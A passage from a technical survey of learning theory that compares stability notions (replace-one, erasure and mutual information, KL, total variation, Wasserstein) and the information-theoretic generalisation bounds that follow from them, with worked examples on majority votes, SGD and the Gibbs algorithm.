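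Conversely, a near-minimiser that learns under every μ must be universally average replace-one stable, but learning under a single μ does not imply stability. Suppose the hypotheses are the finite subsets of [0, 1], and the loss is 1 if the example lies outside the subset and 0 otherwise. Under any continuous μ, every hypothesis has an expected loss of 1 on new data, so every algorithm learns. An algorithm that returns its sample as the subset has a training loss of 0, so its generalisation gap is 1 and it is not stable.

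These results lead to the main theorem, that a problem is learnable if and only if it has a near-minimiser that is uniformly replace-one stable. We can construct one by taking any algorithm that learns the problem and running it on only √n of the n examples. Replacing any of the other examples doesn't change the output, so for a loss between −B and B, the change in loss averaged over all n positions is at most 2B/√n. This construction is a poor way to learn, because with 10,000 examples it uses only 100.

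If the algorithm picks its √n examples at random, any one example has only a small chance of affecting the output, and the algorithm becomes uniformly stable in the full worst-case sense. For instance, a vote among 11 labels picked at random from the 101 has γ of at most 11/101, or about 0.11, compared with 1 for the full vote. But the smaller vote is less accurate. If 60% of labels under μ are ones, the vote among 11 outputs the wrong label about 25% of the time, compared with about 2% for the full vote. With randomisation allowed, uniform stability still excludes many good algorithms, but every learnable problem has a uniformly stable algorithm that learns it.

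### Stochastic gradient descent from a given starting point

Hardt, Recht and Singer's stability bounds for stochastic gradient descent use the largest possible gradient and curvature. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kuzborskij and Lampert, 2018) replaces some of these constants with averages over μ that depend on the starting weights w_1. Its "on-average stability" is the signed expected change in loss at the fresh draw, maximised over the position of the swapped example.

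The analysis covers a single pass through the data in random order, with T ≤ n steps. It assumes that the loss is non-negative and L-Lipschitz, that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two weight vectors, and that the variance of the gradient across examples is at most σ². The single pass matters because the weights do not yet depend on an example when the algorithm uses it, so the example's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of L_μ.

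For convex losses and step sizes c/√t ≤ 1/β, their bound is of order

√(c(L_μ(w_1) − L_μ(w_opt))) × T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n

The proof follows the worst-case proof but keeps the expected length of each gradient instead of replacing it with L. Long average gradients make L_μ fall quickly, but apart from the effect of noise, L_μ can fall by at most L_μ(w_1) − L_μ(w_opt) in total. Starting close to the best loss therefore limits how long the gradients can be during training.

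The worst-case bound for the same step sizes is of order √T/n. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps, √T/n is 0.01 and T^(1/4)/n is 0.001. The second term of the new bound still contains √T/n, so a good starting point helps only if σ is small. If the starting loss is zero, the algorithm never moves and is perfectly stable.

Without convexity, the bound also depends on the curvature of the loss. Kuzborskij and Lampert now assume a loss in [0, 1], step sizes c/t, and a matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) that changes by at most ρ times the distance between weight vectors. If the final weights are on average no worse than w_1, their bound is of order

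(1 + 1/(cγ_1)) × (L_μ(w_1) T)^(cγ_1/(1 + cγ_1)) / n

Up to logarithmic factors, γ_1 is the smaller of β and

E||∇²ℓ(w_1, Z)|| + ρ(cσ + √(c(L_μ(w_1) − L_μ(w_opt))))

The first term is the average curvature at the start, and the rest allows for how much the curvature can change as the weights move. The worst-case bound has a similar form with β in place of γ_1. For one full pass, the new bound shrinks as n^(−1/(1 + cγ_1)), which is n^(−0.5) when cγ_1 = 1 and about n^(−0.91) when cγ_1 = 0.1. It therefore helps to start in a flat region with a low loss. If the training loss also vanishes fast enough, the rate for one full pass improves to 1/n.

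To compare the bounds, they trained a network with three convolutional layers and about 18,000 parameters on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The data-dependent bound was roughly ten times smaller than the worst-case one. It shrank further when they recomputed it from seven partly trained starting points, 200 steps apart, and they attribute this to the falling validation loss. Using the largest values seen during training, they estimated L at 78.72, β at 1,692.28 and ρ at 3,823.73.

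However, the theorem does not cover this experiment, which used c = 0.001. The theorem requires c to be at most 1/β, which is 0.00059 with the estimated β, and also at most 1/(16β²(log T)²), which is below 2.2 × 10^-8 for any run of three or more steps. Steps small enough to meet the second condition would barely move the weights. The tenfold improvement comes from comparing two formulas, and neither the theorem nor the experiment guarantees it for the trained network.

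### When μ is unknown

All these averages face the objection that μ is unknown, so a bound that depends on it cannot certify anything by itself.

One answer is to take the worst case over μ while still averaging over datasets, as universal stability does. For the majority vote, the gap is largest at p = 0.5, so it is at most 0.0398 for every μ. This bound is 25 times smaller than the one from uniform stability and also requires no assumptions about μ, but it does not shrink when μ is favourable.

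We can recover some of that benefit from data. Suppose 91 of the 101 labels are ones. Then p is at least 0.75 with 99% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample fraction is likely to stray from its expected value. The gap is 1.7 × 10^-8 at p = 0.75 and smaller for any larger p.

Kuzborskij and Lampert give the same answer for gradient descent. Suppose a user has K candidate starting points, such as models trained on related tasks. Each candidate's average loss on a sample of n examples estimates its loss on new data, with an error of order √(log K/n) for all K at once. For 10 candidates and 10,000 examples, that is about 0.015. With a convex loss, the user should start from the candidate with the lowest average loss. Without convexity, the choice also depends on the average curvature at each candidate, which takes much less computation to estimate than the full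 Hessian. The candidates must be fixed before the user sees the sample, since otherwise their average losses may underestimate their losses on new data.

The constants L, β and ρ are harder to estimate, because they are maxima over all weights and examples. The largest value seen during training can underestimate the maximum but not exceed it, so a bound computed from it may fall below the true gap. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker observed this on the two-crescent data, where their numerical version of Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound "consistently violates soundness". They propose certified estimates instead.

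These answers all work only if the examples come from a fixed distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2011), in *Stability Conditions for Online Learnability*, study learners that receive examples one at a time from an adversary who knows the algorithm. They prove that regularised minimisers can compete with the best fixed hypothesis in hindsight if, for every dataset, leaving out the last example hardly changes the loss on that example. They also describe a near-minimiser that has a slightly weaker form of stability and learns from independent draws, but fails against the adversary.

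## The information view: what the output reveals about one example

Average replace-one stability, like uniform stability, depends on the loss function, so it must be recalculated for each new loss. The information view also averages over μ but measures changes in the output itself, so the same number applies to every loss.

Suppose someone knows μ, the algorithm and every training example except Z_i. Looking at the output W may help them work out Z_i. The conditional mutual information I(W; Z_i | S^-i) measures how much it helps on average, and its sum over the sample is the erasure information:

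I^-(S;W) = Σ_i I(W; Z_i | S^-i)

An algorithm is ε-stable with respect to μ in erasure information if I^-(S;W) ≤ nε when the examples come from μ. It is ε-stable with respect to μ in mutual information if I(S;W) ≤ nε. In both cases ε is an amount of information per example.

Raginsky and colleagues proposed several such measures of stability in 2016 and described them as complementary to Russo and Zou's method, which uses the information between the output and the training losses of all available hypotheses. In his 2019 lectures, Raginsky set out the two definitions above and gave short proofs of how they relate to each other and to KL-stability. The term "erasure information" comes from earlier work by Verdú and Weissman. The book chapter *Information-Theoretic Stability and Generalization* (2021) covers both quantities and their total-variation counterparts, and applies them to differentially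 private algorithms and to the Gibbs algorithm, which samples hypotheses, favouring those with low training loss.

Papers scale the bound on the mutual information differently. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) calls an algorithm (ε, D)-stable, where D is the data distribution, if the mutual information is at most ε instead of nε. *Privacy Implies Stability* (2026) extends the definition to quantum learners and counts the information in the whole output, including any quantum system left over after the learner returns its hypothesis.

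### Where the fresh draw enters

Each term of the erasure information is an average KL divergence:

I(W; Z_i | S^-i) = E[D(P_{W|S} || P_{W|S^-i})]

The first distribution, P_{W|S}, describes the output when the whole sample is known, and the second, P_{W|S^-i}, describes it when Z_i is unknown. The second is the output distribution on S^(i) averaged over a fresh draw Z_i' from μ, so it is a mixture of output distributions, each from a full sample of n examples. The distribution μ therefore determines both which datasets are likely and which replacements go into the mixture.

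For a deterministic learner, the divergence simplifies to log(1/π), where π is the probability that a fresh draw at position i leaves the output unchanged. An example therefore contributes a lot only if most replacements would change the output.

In the majority vote of 101 labels, the divergence is zero unless the other 100 labels split evenly. If the labels are fair, π is 0.5 at an even split and the divergence is 0.693 nats. An even split has probability 0.0796, so each example contributes 0.055 nats, and the erasure information, summed over all 101 examples, is 5.57 nats. If 90% of labels under μ are ones, each example contributes only 1.7 × 10^-24 nats.

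### From pairs of datasets to the mixture

KL-stability compares the outputs on two datasets, while erasure information compares the output on one dataset with a mixture. Raginsky connects them by convexity.

First, D(P||Q) is convex in Q, because it is the average of −log Q under P plus a term that does not involve Q. The divergence from P to a mixture is therefore at most the average of the divergences from P to the mixture's components.

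Second, apply this to the mixture over fresh draws and average over the sample:

I(W; Z_i | S^-i) ≤ E[D(P_{W|S} || P_{W|S^(i)})]

Third, if the algorithm is ε-KL-stable, then every divergence on the right is at most ε for every μ. Summing over i gives I^-(S;W) ≤ nε, so ε-KL-stability implies ε-stability in erasure information with respect to every μ.

Each step can loosen the bound. The noisy average of 100 coin tosses is 0.005-KL-stable, and the divergence reaches 0.005 whenever a toss changes. For a fair coin, a fresh toss matches the old one half the time, so the average divergence between pairs is 0.0025. The mixture lies between the two possible output distributions, so measuring divergence from the mixture halves the average again, to about 0.00125.

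| Quantity | Noisy average, fair coin | Noisy average, 90% heads | Vote, fair labels | Vote, 90% ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-stability constant | 0.005 | 0.005 | infinite | infinite |
| Average divergence between pairs | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | infinite | infinite |
| Erasure information per example | 0.00125 | 0.00045 | 0.055 | 1.7 × 10^-24 |
| Mutual information per example | 0.0011 | 0.00043 | 0.0069 | 6.4 × 10^-25 |

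The vote is deterministic, so the divergence between a pair is infinite whenever a fresh draw flips the result. This happens with positive probability, so the average divergence is also infinite. The mixture, however, gives positive probability to every result that a fresh draw could produce, including the actual one. Erasure information can still be infinite for other deterministic learners. For example, if the output is the exact average of Gaussian measurements, a fresh draw reproduces it with probability zero, so π = 0.

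The mixture also has an optimality property. For any other reference distribution Q that depends only on S^-i,

E[D(P_{W|S} || Q)] = I(W; Z_i | S^-i) + E[D(P_{W|S^-i} || Q)]

The last term is never negative, so every choice of Q gives an upper bound. One convenient choice is the algorithm's output distribution after training on the other n − 1 examples, which requires no fresh draws. Feldman and Steinke (2017) used this choice in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* to bound the erasure information, in a version of the theory that covers all distributions over datasets.

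*Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information* (Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues, 2021) applies the same bound to individual examples, but the bound holds only after averaging over Z_i and can fail for a single example. Suppose the vote is 51 ones to 50 zeros, and the algorithm outputs 1 in a tie. Removing a one leaves the output unchanged, so the bound is zero. Changing that one to a zero would flip the output, so with fair labels the example's actual information is 0.693 nats.

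### Erasure information and mutual information

In every column of the table, the mutual information is below the erasure information. This is always true when the examples are independent. Write Z_<i for the examples before position i. The chain rule gives

I(S;W) = Σ_i I(W; Z_i | Z_<i)

It is enough to show that each term is at most I(W; Z_i | S^-i). Since Z_i is independent of the earlier examples, the chain rule also gives I(W; Z_i | Z_<i) = I(W, Z_<i; Z_i). Adding the later examples to the pair (W, Z_<i) cannot reduce its information about Z_i, so this is at most I(W, S^-i; Z_i). Finally, Z_i is independent of S^-i, so I(W, S^-i; Z_i) = I(W; Z_i | S^-i). Summing over i gives

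I(S;W) ≤ I^-(S;W)

Stability in erasure information therefore implies stability in mutual information, with the same ε.

Erasure information can be much larger than mutual information. The vote has only two possible outputs, so its mutual information is at most 0.693 nats, about an eighth of its erasure information for fair labels. The parity of 101 fair labels, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd, also has a mutual information of 0.693 nats. But each label determines the parity once the others are known, so erasure information counts the same bit 101 times, for a total of about 70 nats.

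Stability in erasure information is thus the stronger condition, but Raginsky notes that it is often easier to prove. One can use the update rule to bound the effect of a single replacement, as in proofs of uniform stability, and then sum over positions. The mutual information involves the output distribution averaged over all samples, which is usually much harder to work out.

The inequality can fail when examples depend on each other. Suppose every example appears twice in the dataset. Then S^-i always contains a copy of Z_i, so the output cannot reveal anything more about it. The erasure information is zero for every algorithm, even one that outputs the whole dataset, which makes the mutual information as large as possible. The proof fails at the two steps that use the independence of Z_i from the other examples. Near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of a video, can cause a milder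 version of the same problem.

### On-average KL-privacy

The average divergence between pairs of datasets is a notion of stability in its own right. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, introduced it as a weaker alternative to differential privacy. An algorithm has ε-on-average KL-privacy for μ if

E[D(P_{W|S} || P_{W|S^(1)})] ≤ ε

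where both the sample and the replacement come from μ. They replaced only the first example, which is enough when the algorithm ignores order. By the convexity argument, such an algorithm is also ε-stable with respect to μ in erasure information.

For the Gibbs algorithm, there is a notion of privacy that is equivalent to generalisation. This algorithm draws a hypothesis w with probability proportional to Q(w) exp(−βL_S(w)), where L_S(w) is the training loss and Q is a distribution fixed before the data arrive. A larger β concentrates the output on hypotheses with low training loss.

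The proof compares the output densities on S and S^(i). The log of their ratio at w is

(β/n)[ℓ(w, Z_i') − ℓ(w, Z_i)] + log K(S^(i)) − log K(S)

Here K is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The samples S and S^(i) have the same distribution, so the two log K terms cancel on average. With w drawn from the output distribution on S, the first part has mean (β/n) E[ℓ(W, Z_i') − ℓ(W, Z_i)]. Averaging over i turns the difference in losses into the generalisation gap:

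average divergence between pairs = (β/n) × gap

This result applies to the noisy coin average, which is the Gibbs algorithm for squared loss with β = 50 and a flat Q. Multiplying its gap of 0.005 by 50/100 gives 0.0025, the figure in the table.

The equality has two further consequences. A KL divergence is never negative, so the expected training loss of a Gibbs algorithm never exceeds its expected loss on new data. It also gives a lower bound on the gap. Summing over positions, the erasure information is at most β times the gap, so

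gap ≥ I^-(S;W)/β ≥ I(S;W)/β

Wang and colleagues proved the mutual information bound in a different way. At a fixed β, if this algorithm reveals a lot about the data, it overfits. This isn't true of algorithms in general, because an algorithm can reveal information that doesn't affect its losses.

In one simulation, the algorithm released the average of 100 draws from a truncated normal distribution with added Laplace noise. In another, it sampled the slope of a one-dimensional regression. The rescaled average divergence matched the measured gap in both, and was orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case differential privacy parameter.

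### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Total variation distance avoids the infinite values of KL divergence. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of outputs, so it is always between 0 and 1. Replacing the KL divergence in the erasure information gives a total-variation version of stability:

(1/n) Σ_i E[TV(P_{W|S}, P_{W|S^-i})] ≤ ε

For the vote with fair labels, the distance is 0.5 when the other labels split evenly and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.0398, the same as the gap. Bassily and colleagues use a worst-case version that compares all pairs of datasets differing in one example. The vote's value under that version is 1, the largest possible.

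A related quantity, due to Alabdulmohsin, does not condition on the other examples. It is the total variation distance from the joint distribution of the output and a randomly chosen training example to the distribution they would have if they were independent. This distance equals the largest gap that any loss with values in [0, 1] could have for the given algorithm and μ, because the gap is the difference between the expected loss under these two distributions, and total variation is the largest such difference over all functions with values in [0, 1]. *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning* (2016) describes the result as an equivalence between this kind of stability and a small gap for all bounded losses at once. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* points out that the restriction to bounded losses is a limitation.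 A rare change in the output has little effect on total variation but could change an unbounded loss enormously.

Total variation also treats a tiny change in the weights like a large one. Regularised minimisation with L = 1, λ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples moves the weights by at most 0.002 when one example changes. If they move at all, the total variation distance between the two outputs is 1. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far the outputs move. For p ≥ 1,

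W_p(P, Q) = (inf E||X − Y||^p)^(1/p)

where the infimum is over all ways of generating X from P and Y from Q together. For the regularised minimiser it is at most 0.002. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the weights, the expected loss changes by at most L times W_1, so the distance leads directly to a stability bound.

This argument needs the Lipschitz condition, so *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) measures stability with a Lipschitz surrogate when the training loss does not satisfy it. *Tighter expected generalization error bounds via Wasserstein distance* (2021) notes that Wasserstein distance can also be hard to calculate. Gaussian outputs are an exception. If their coordinates are independent, the squared W_2 distance is the squared distance between the means plus the squared distance between the vectors of standard deviations.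 *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference* (2025) uses this formula to bound the gap of learners that output Gaussian distributions over weights.

Changing one toss in the noisy coin average moves the output by 0.01 in Wasserstein distance, whatever the noise level, whereas doubling the noise divides the KL divergence by four. Rounding the weights cannot increase the KL divergence or the total variation distance, but it can increase the Wasserstein distance, because a shift of 0.001 can become a jump of a whole rounding step. The Wasserstein distance also depends on the units of the weights, unlike the other two measures.

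### Comparison with uniform stability

Uniform stability measures the largest change in loss over all datasets, while information stability measures the average change in the output distribution under μ. Neither implies the other. The majority vote has a uniform stability constant of 1 for every μ, but its erasure information is finite and may be negligible. Regularised minimisation has a constant of 0.002 in the example above, but its erasure information is typically infinite when the data are continuous.

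Measuring information in the output can include information that has no effect on predictions, even when everything is finite. Suppose a classifier stores its first training example in a field that it never uses for prediction. If there are a million equally likely examples, this can add as much as 13.8 nats of information while leaving every prediction and the generalisation gap unchanged. The stored example does not affect uniform stability because the loss does not depend on it. For neural networks, Harutyunyan and colleagues measure how much an example affects the weights separately from how much it affects the predictions.

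Like the averaged change in loss, the erasure information depends on the unknown μ. KL-stability gives a guarantee for every μ, but it again takes the worst case over datasets. Sometimes counting the possible outputs is enough to get a bound for every μ. The vote, for example, has two possible outputs, so its mutual information is at most log 2.

### Another meaning of "distribution-dependent"

Under Raginsky's definition, the same algorithm can be stable for one μ and not for another. Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023), in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, use "distribution-dependent" in a different sense. They call a learner stable if its output distribution P_{W|S} is close to a reference distribution, called a prior. Both of their versions require stability for every μ, but distribution-independent stability requires one prior that works for every μ, while distribution-dependent stability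 lets the prior change with μ.

Mutual information fits this scheme because, for any prior P,

E[D(P_{W|S} || P)] = I(S;W) + D(P_W || P)

The best prior is therefore P_W, the average output distribution over samples from μ. For the vote, P_W is split 50/50 when the labels are fair and puts almost all its weight on 1 when 90% of labels are ones. Moran and colleagues call a learner MI-stable if I(S;W) is at most f(n) for every μ, where f(n)/n shrinks to zero. In Raginsky's terms, the learner is ε-stable in mutual information with respect to every μ, where ε is the same for all μ and shrinks to zero as n grows.

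Their other names can also mislead. Their KL-stability compares the output with a prior, while Bassily and colleagues' version compares the outputs on two datasets. The vote satisfies their definition, because a 50/50 prior gives a divergence of at most log 2 for any dataset, but it fails Bassily and colleagues' definition. Their total-variation stability requires the average distance to a prior to shrink to zero as the sample grows. With fair labels, the vote's average distance from every prior is 0.5, whatever the sample size, even though the effect of replacing a single label shrinks as 1/√n.

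They collect results showing that several of these notions are equivalent in a weak sense, meaning that if a set of hypotheses has a successful learner of one kind, it also has one of the other kind. A learner succeeds if its error on new data shrinks to zero, at a common rate, for every μ that some hypothesis in the set can fit perfectly. By this standard, MI-stability is equivalent to differential privacy with a small allowance δ. A particular learner may still satisfy only one of the two. The vote, for example, is MI-stable but not differentially private.

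Because of this equivalence, some problems that a uniformly stable learner can solve have no MI-stable learner. One example is learning a classifier that predicts 1 above some cut-off on the real line and 0 below it. No differentially private learner succeeds on this problem for every such μ, so no MI-stable learner does either. A standard learner run on √n randomly chosen examples does succeed, and it is uniformly stable.

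## How information stability bounds the generalisation gap

The generalisation gap compares two ways of pairing an output with a sample. The expected training loss scores W on the sample that produced it. The expected loss on new data is the same as the expected average loss of W on a second sample, drawn from μ independently of W. The two differ only because W depends on S, so a limit on that dependence also limits the gap. If ℓ(w, Z) is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² for every hypothesis w, then

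|gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n)

For a loss between 0 and 1, σ² is 1/4 and the right side is √(I(S;W)/(2n)).

Russo and Zou (2016) proved a version of this bound for finite sets of hypotheses, using the information between W and the training losses of all the hypotheses. In *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, Xu and Raginsky extended it to infinite sets and restated it with I(S;W), which is never smaller than Russo and Zou's quantity but can be much easier to calculate. Alabdulmohsin (2014) had already used total variation to derive the same inequality in *A Mathematical Theory of Learning*, for losses between 0 and 1 and learners that ignore the order of their examples.

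### The decoupling proof

The proof has four steps.

First, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives a lower bound on a KL divergence. For any distributions P and Q, and any function F for which E_Q[e^F] is finite,

D(P||Q) ≥ E_P[F] − log E_Q[e^F]

To see why, let Q_F be the distribution formed by multiplying the probability of each outcome under Q by e^F and rescaling so that the total is 1. The left side minus the right side equals D(P||Q_F), which cannot be negative.

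Second, let P be the joint distribution of S and W, and let Q be the distribution they would have if they were independent with the same marginals. Then D(P||Q) is I(S;W). Take F = λ(L_μ(W) − L_S(W)) for some λ > 0. Its mean under P is λ times the gap, so

λ × gap ≤ I(S;W) + log E_Q[exp(λ(L_μ(W) − L_S(W)))]

Third, use the sub-Gaussian assumption on the last term. Under Q the output is independent of the sample, so it can be held fixed at some w. L_S(w) is an average of n independent losses with mean L_μ(w), so its sub-Gaussian parameter is σ²/n and the expected exponential is at most exp(λ²σ²/(2n)). This limit is the same for every w, so it survives averaging over w. Dividing by λ gives

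gap ≤ I(S;W)/λ + λσ²/(2n)

The fourth step is to choose the λ that minimises the sum. The two terms are equal at the minimum, which gives λ = √(2n I(S;W))/σ and a sum of √(2σ² I(S;W)/n). Repeating the argument with the sign of F reversed gives the same upper bound on −gap.

The subtraction of L_μ(W) in the second step matters because hypotheses can differ widely in expected loss, so the loss of a randomly drawn hypothesis may vary far more than the loss of any fixed one. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) repeats an extreme example with ℓ(w, z) = w + z and Gaussian data. Every fixed w has a sub-Gaussian loss, but if W has a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, the loss has no finite mean. Xu and Raginsky's 2017 proof leaves out the subtraction, so the step can fail. The theorem still holds, and Raginsky avoids the problem in his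 lectures by applying the inequality to one hypothesis at a time.

The bound for stable algorithms follows at once. If an algorithm is ε-stable with respect to μ, in either mutual information or erasure information, then I(S;W) ≤ nε and

|gap| ≤ √(2σ²ε)

For a loss in [0, 1] this is √(ε/2), the same bound that Pinsker's inequality gives for an ε-KL-stable algorithm. The information-theoretic bound is therefore no tighter if we know only the algorithm's KL-stability constant, but it is tighter when the average information under μ is below the worst case.

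Because the bound is proportional to √ε, halving it requires cutting ε to a quarter of its value. A bound of 0.01 on the gap requires an ε of 0.0002 nats per example. If the total information stays constant as the sample grows, the bound shrinks as 1/√n. This happens, for example, when the algorithm chooses among k hypotheses, because I(S;W) is then at most log k.

Only the third step uses the sub-Gaussian assumption, and any other upper bound on the log of the expected exponential could take its place. Bu and colleagues use another such bound to cover squared error with Gaussian data, where no single σ² works for every hypothesis.

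### One example at a time

The expected training loss is an average of the terms E[ℓ(W, Z_i)], and each term depends only on the joint distribution of W and one example. Information about how the examples combine cannot affect it. Bu and colleagues therefore apply the decoupling argument to each pair (W, Z_i) separately, with a sample size of one, and average the results:

|gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ_i √(2σ² I(W; Z_i))

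A variant picks one training example at random. Let J be a position chosen uniformly from 1 to n, independently of the sample and the output. The expected training loss is then E[ℓ(W, Z_J)], and a single use of the decoupling argument gives

|gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(W; Z_J))

Raginsky interprets this as a condition for generalisation, namely that the output must not reveal much about a randomly chosen training example. *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Convexity of Information Measures* (2022) extends the same idea to several other measures of distance by averaging the n joint distributions of the output and each example.

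Neither bound is ever worse than the one with I(S;W). For independent examples, I(W; Z_i | Z_<i) equals I(W, Z_<i; Z_i), which is at least I(W; Z_i). Summing over i gives Σ_i I(W; Z_i) ≤ I(S;W). An average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the individual-example bound is at most √(2σ² I(S;W)/n). For the random index, losing track of the position can only reduce the information, so

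I(W; Z_J) ≤ I(W, J; Z_J) = (1/n) Σ_i I(W; Z_i) ≤ I(S;W)/n

When W is the parity of 101 fair labels and the loss is 0–1, the erasure information of about 70 nats gives a bound of 0.589, while the mutual information of 0.693 nats gives 0.059. Each individual label is independent of the parity, so I(W; Z_i) is zero for every i and the gap is exactly zero.

Which of the two refinements is better depends on the learner. If the learner returns its whole sample of 101 fair labels, its output reveals every Z_i, so the individual-example bound is 0.589. The random-index bound is only 0.050, because someone who sees the sample but does not know J can only guess Z_J from the fraction of ones. The individual-example bound is smaller when the learner returns only its first example, with n = 100 and a million equally likely examples. It averages one large square root with 99 zeros and comes to 0.026. The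 random-index bound mixes the one dependent case with the 99 independent ones before taking the square root, and comes to 0.20.

### Total variation

For a loss between 0 and 1, Alabdulmohsin's total variation distance bounds the gap without a square root:

|gap| ≤ TV(P_{W,Z_J}, P_W ⊗ μ)

where P_W ⊗ μ is the distribution of an independent pair. By Pinsker's inequality, the right side is at most √(I(W; Z_J)/2), so this bound is never worse than the random-index bound.

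The distance equals the largest gap of any such loss, and Alabdulmohsin's proof shows which loss reaches it. That loss is 0 when z is more common among the training examples that lead to output w than it is under μ, and 1 otherwise. A loss reaches the bound only if it follows this pattern.

The majority vote does so with the 0–1 loss. When the vote is 1, ones are over-represented among the training labels, and the loss is 0 on ones and 1 on zeros. This holds for any proportion of ones under μ, so the bound is always exact. In a simulation with 1,000 samples of 100 fair labels, Alabdulmohsin found an average training error of 0.4613. Adding the bound of 0.0398 gives 0.5011, compared with a true error of 0.5.

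If the output is instead the average of the 100 labels and the loss is the squared error, the gap is 0.005, but the total variation distance is still 0.0398. The distance is larger than the gap because it covers every loss that could be computed from the average, including the error of a majority vote.

The bound also depends on what counts as the output. Alabdulmohsin considers a classifier that predicts 1 with probability equal to the fraction of ones in its sample. If the output is the fraction, the bound for 100 fair labels is again 0.0398. If the output is the prediction drawn with that probability, the bound falls to 0.005, which is the true gap. The training procedure and its errors are the same in both cases, but the second output leaves out the fraction.

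### The majority vote under each bound

The vote among 101 labels, scored with the 0–1 loss, allows an exact comparison.

| Bound | Fair labels | 90% ones |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure information | 0.166 | 9.2 × 10^-13 |
| Mutual information I(S;W) | 0.059 | 5.7 × 10^-13 |
| Individual example I(W; Z_i) | 0.040 | 5.5 × 10^-13 |
| Total variation | 0.0398 | 9.4 × 10^-25 |
| True gap | 0.0398 | 9.4 × 10^-25 |

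With fair labels, each example contributes 0.055 nats of erasure information, so the first bound is √(0.055/2), four times the true gap. Someone who knows the other 100 labels learns Z_i from the vote whenever those labels tie. Knowing them does not change the training loss at Z_i, so conditioning on them can only loosen the bound.

But most of the looseness here comes from averaging the information over all values of the other labels, S^-i, before taking the square root. It is equally valid to apply the decoupling argument separately for each value of S^-i, take the square root, and then average. At a tie, the information is 0.693 nats, which gives a bound of 0.589, while the true difference is 0.5. Away from a tie, the bound and the true difference are both zero. Ties have probability 0.0796, so the average bound is 0.047, which is less than the bound from I(S;W).

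Whether the square root is taken first matters more when ties are rarer. With fair labels, the gap and the erasure information per example both shrink as 1/√n, but the square root of the information shrinks only as n^(−1/4). For about 640,000 fair labels, where a tie has probability 0.001, the gap is 0.0005 and the erasure bound is 0.019. With 101 labels, each equal to 1 with probability 0.9, taking the square root first gives 2.1 × 10^-24, close to the true gap, while all three information bounds in the table are near 10^-12.

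The bound from I(S;W) conditions each term only on the earlier examples. With fair labels, the vote carries 0.693 nats of information about the sample. The individual terms I(W; Z_i) are about 0.0032 nats each and add up to 0.32 nats, less than half of the total. The rest is information about combinations of labels, which cannot affect the training loss. Excluding this information gives a bound of 0.03982, compared with a true gap of 0.03979. The small difference comes from Pinsker's inequality, which is nearly exact when two distributions on two outcomes are both close to even.

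No learner could have a larger gap on 101 fair labels with a loss in [0, 1]. The data-processing inequality for total variation, which Alabdulmohsin also proves, implies that the total variation distance is largest for a learner that returns its entire sample. For these fair labels, that distance is also 0.0398.

I(W; Z_i) never gives a worse bound than the erasure information, but it is usually harder to calculate because it requires averaging the output distribution over all the other examples.

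### The Gibbs algorithm

The Gibbs algorithm, which draws w with probability proportional to Q(w) exp(−βL_S(w)), is a case where the erasure information is easier to bound. The information bound itself leads to this algorithm. With β in place of λ, the third step of the decoupling proof gives

E[L_μ(W)] ≤ E[L_S(W)] + I(S;W)/β + βσ²/(2n)

This suggests choosing the algorithm that minimises the expected training loss plus I(S;W)/β. Doing so requires knowing μ, because I(S;W) depends on it. Xu and Raginsky therefore replace the mutual information with the average of D(P_{W|S}||Q), which is at least as large and allows a separate minimisation for each dataset. For a dataset s, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality with F = −βL_s shows that the minimum occurs exactly when the output distribution is Q_F, the Gibbs distribution.

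To bound its erasure information for losses in [0, 1], take two datasets s and s' that differ in one example. Let P and P' be the output distributions on them, and let g(w) = L_s(w) − L_s'(w). Only one of the n losses differs, so g(w) lies between −1/n and 1/n. Writing out the two densities and their normalising constants gives

D(P||P') = log E_P[exp(βg(W))] − β E_P[g(W)]

The right side is the quantity that the sub-Gaussian condition limits. By Hoeffding's lemma, a variable in an interval of length 2/n has parameter 1/n², so

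D(P||P') ≤ β²/(2n²)

The algorithm is therefore KL-stable with ε = β²/(2n²). Summing over the n positions gives

I(S;W) ≤ I^-(S;W) ≤ β²/(2n)

and with σ² = 1/4 the central bound becomes

|gap| ≤ β/(2n)

For β = 100 and n = 1,000, the erasure information is at most 5 nats and the gap is at most 0.05. Xu and Raginsky credit this result to the 2016 paper by Raginsky and colleagues. Xu and Raginsky's own first estimate of the gap, based on the algorithm's differential privacy, is √(β/n), or 0.32 for the same values.

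An example with two hypotheses shows how close the bound is to the true gap. Suppose the algorithm chooses between always predicting 0 and always predicting 1, Q gives each a probability of 1/2, and the sample has 1,000 labels, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. At β = 10 the true gap is about 0.0024 and the bound is 0.005. At β = 100 the gap is about 0.011 and the bound is 0.05. As β grows further, the algorithm approaches the majority vote and the gap levels off near 0.0126, but the bound, β/(2n), keeps growing. The number of hypotheses then gives a better bound, because I(S;W) is at most log 2 and so the gap is at most 0.019 for every β.

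A small β also has a cost, because the algorithm then pays little attention to the data. For a countable set of hypotheses, Xu and Raginsky combine the two effects:

E[L_μ(W)] ≤ L_μ(w_opt) + log(1/Q(w_opt))/β + β/(2n)

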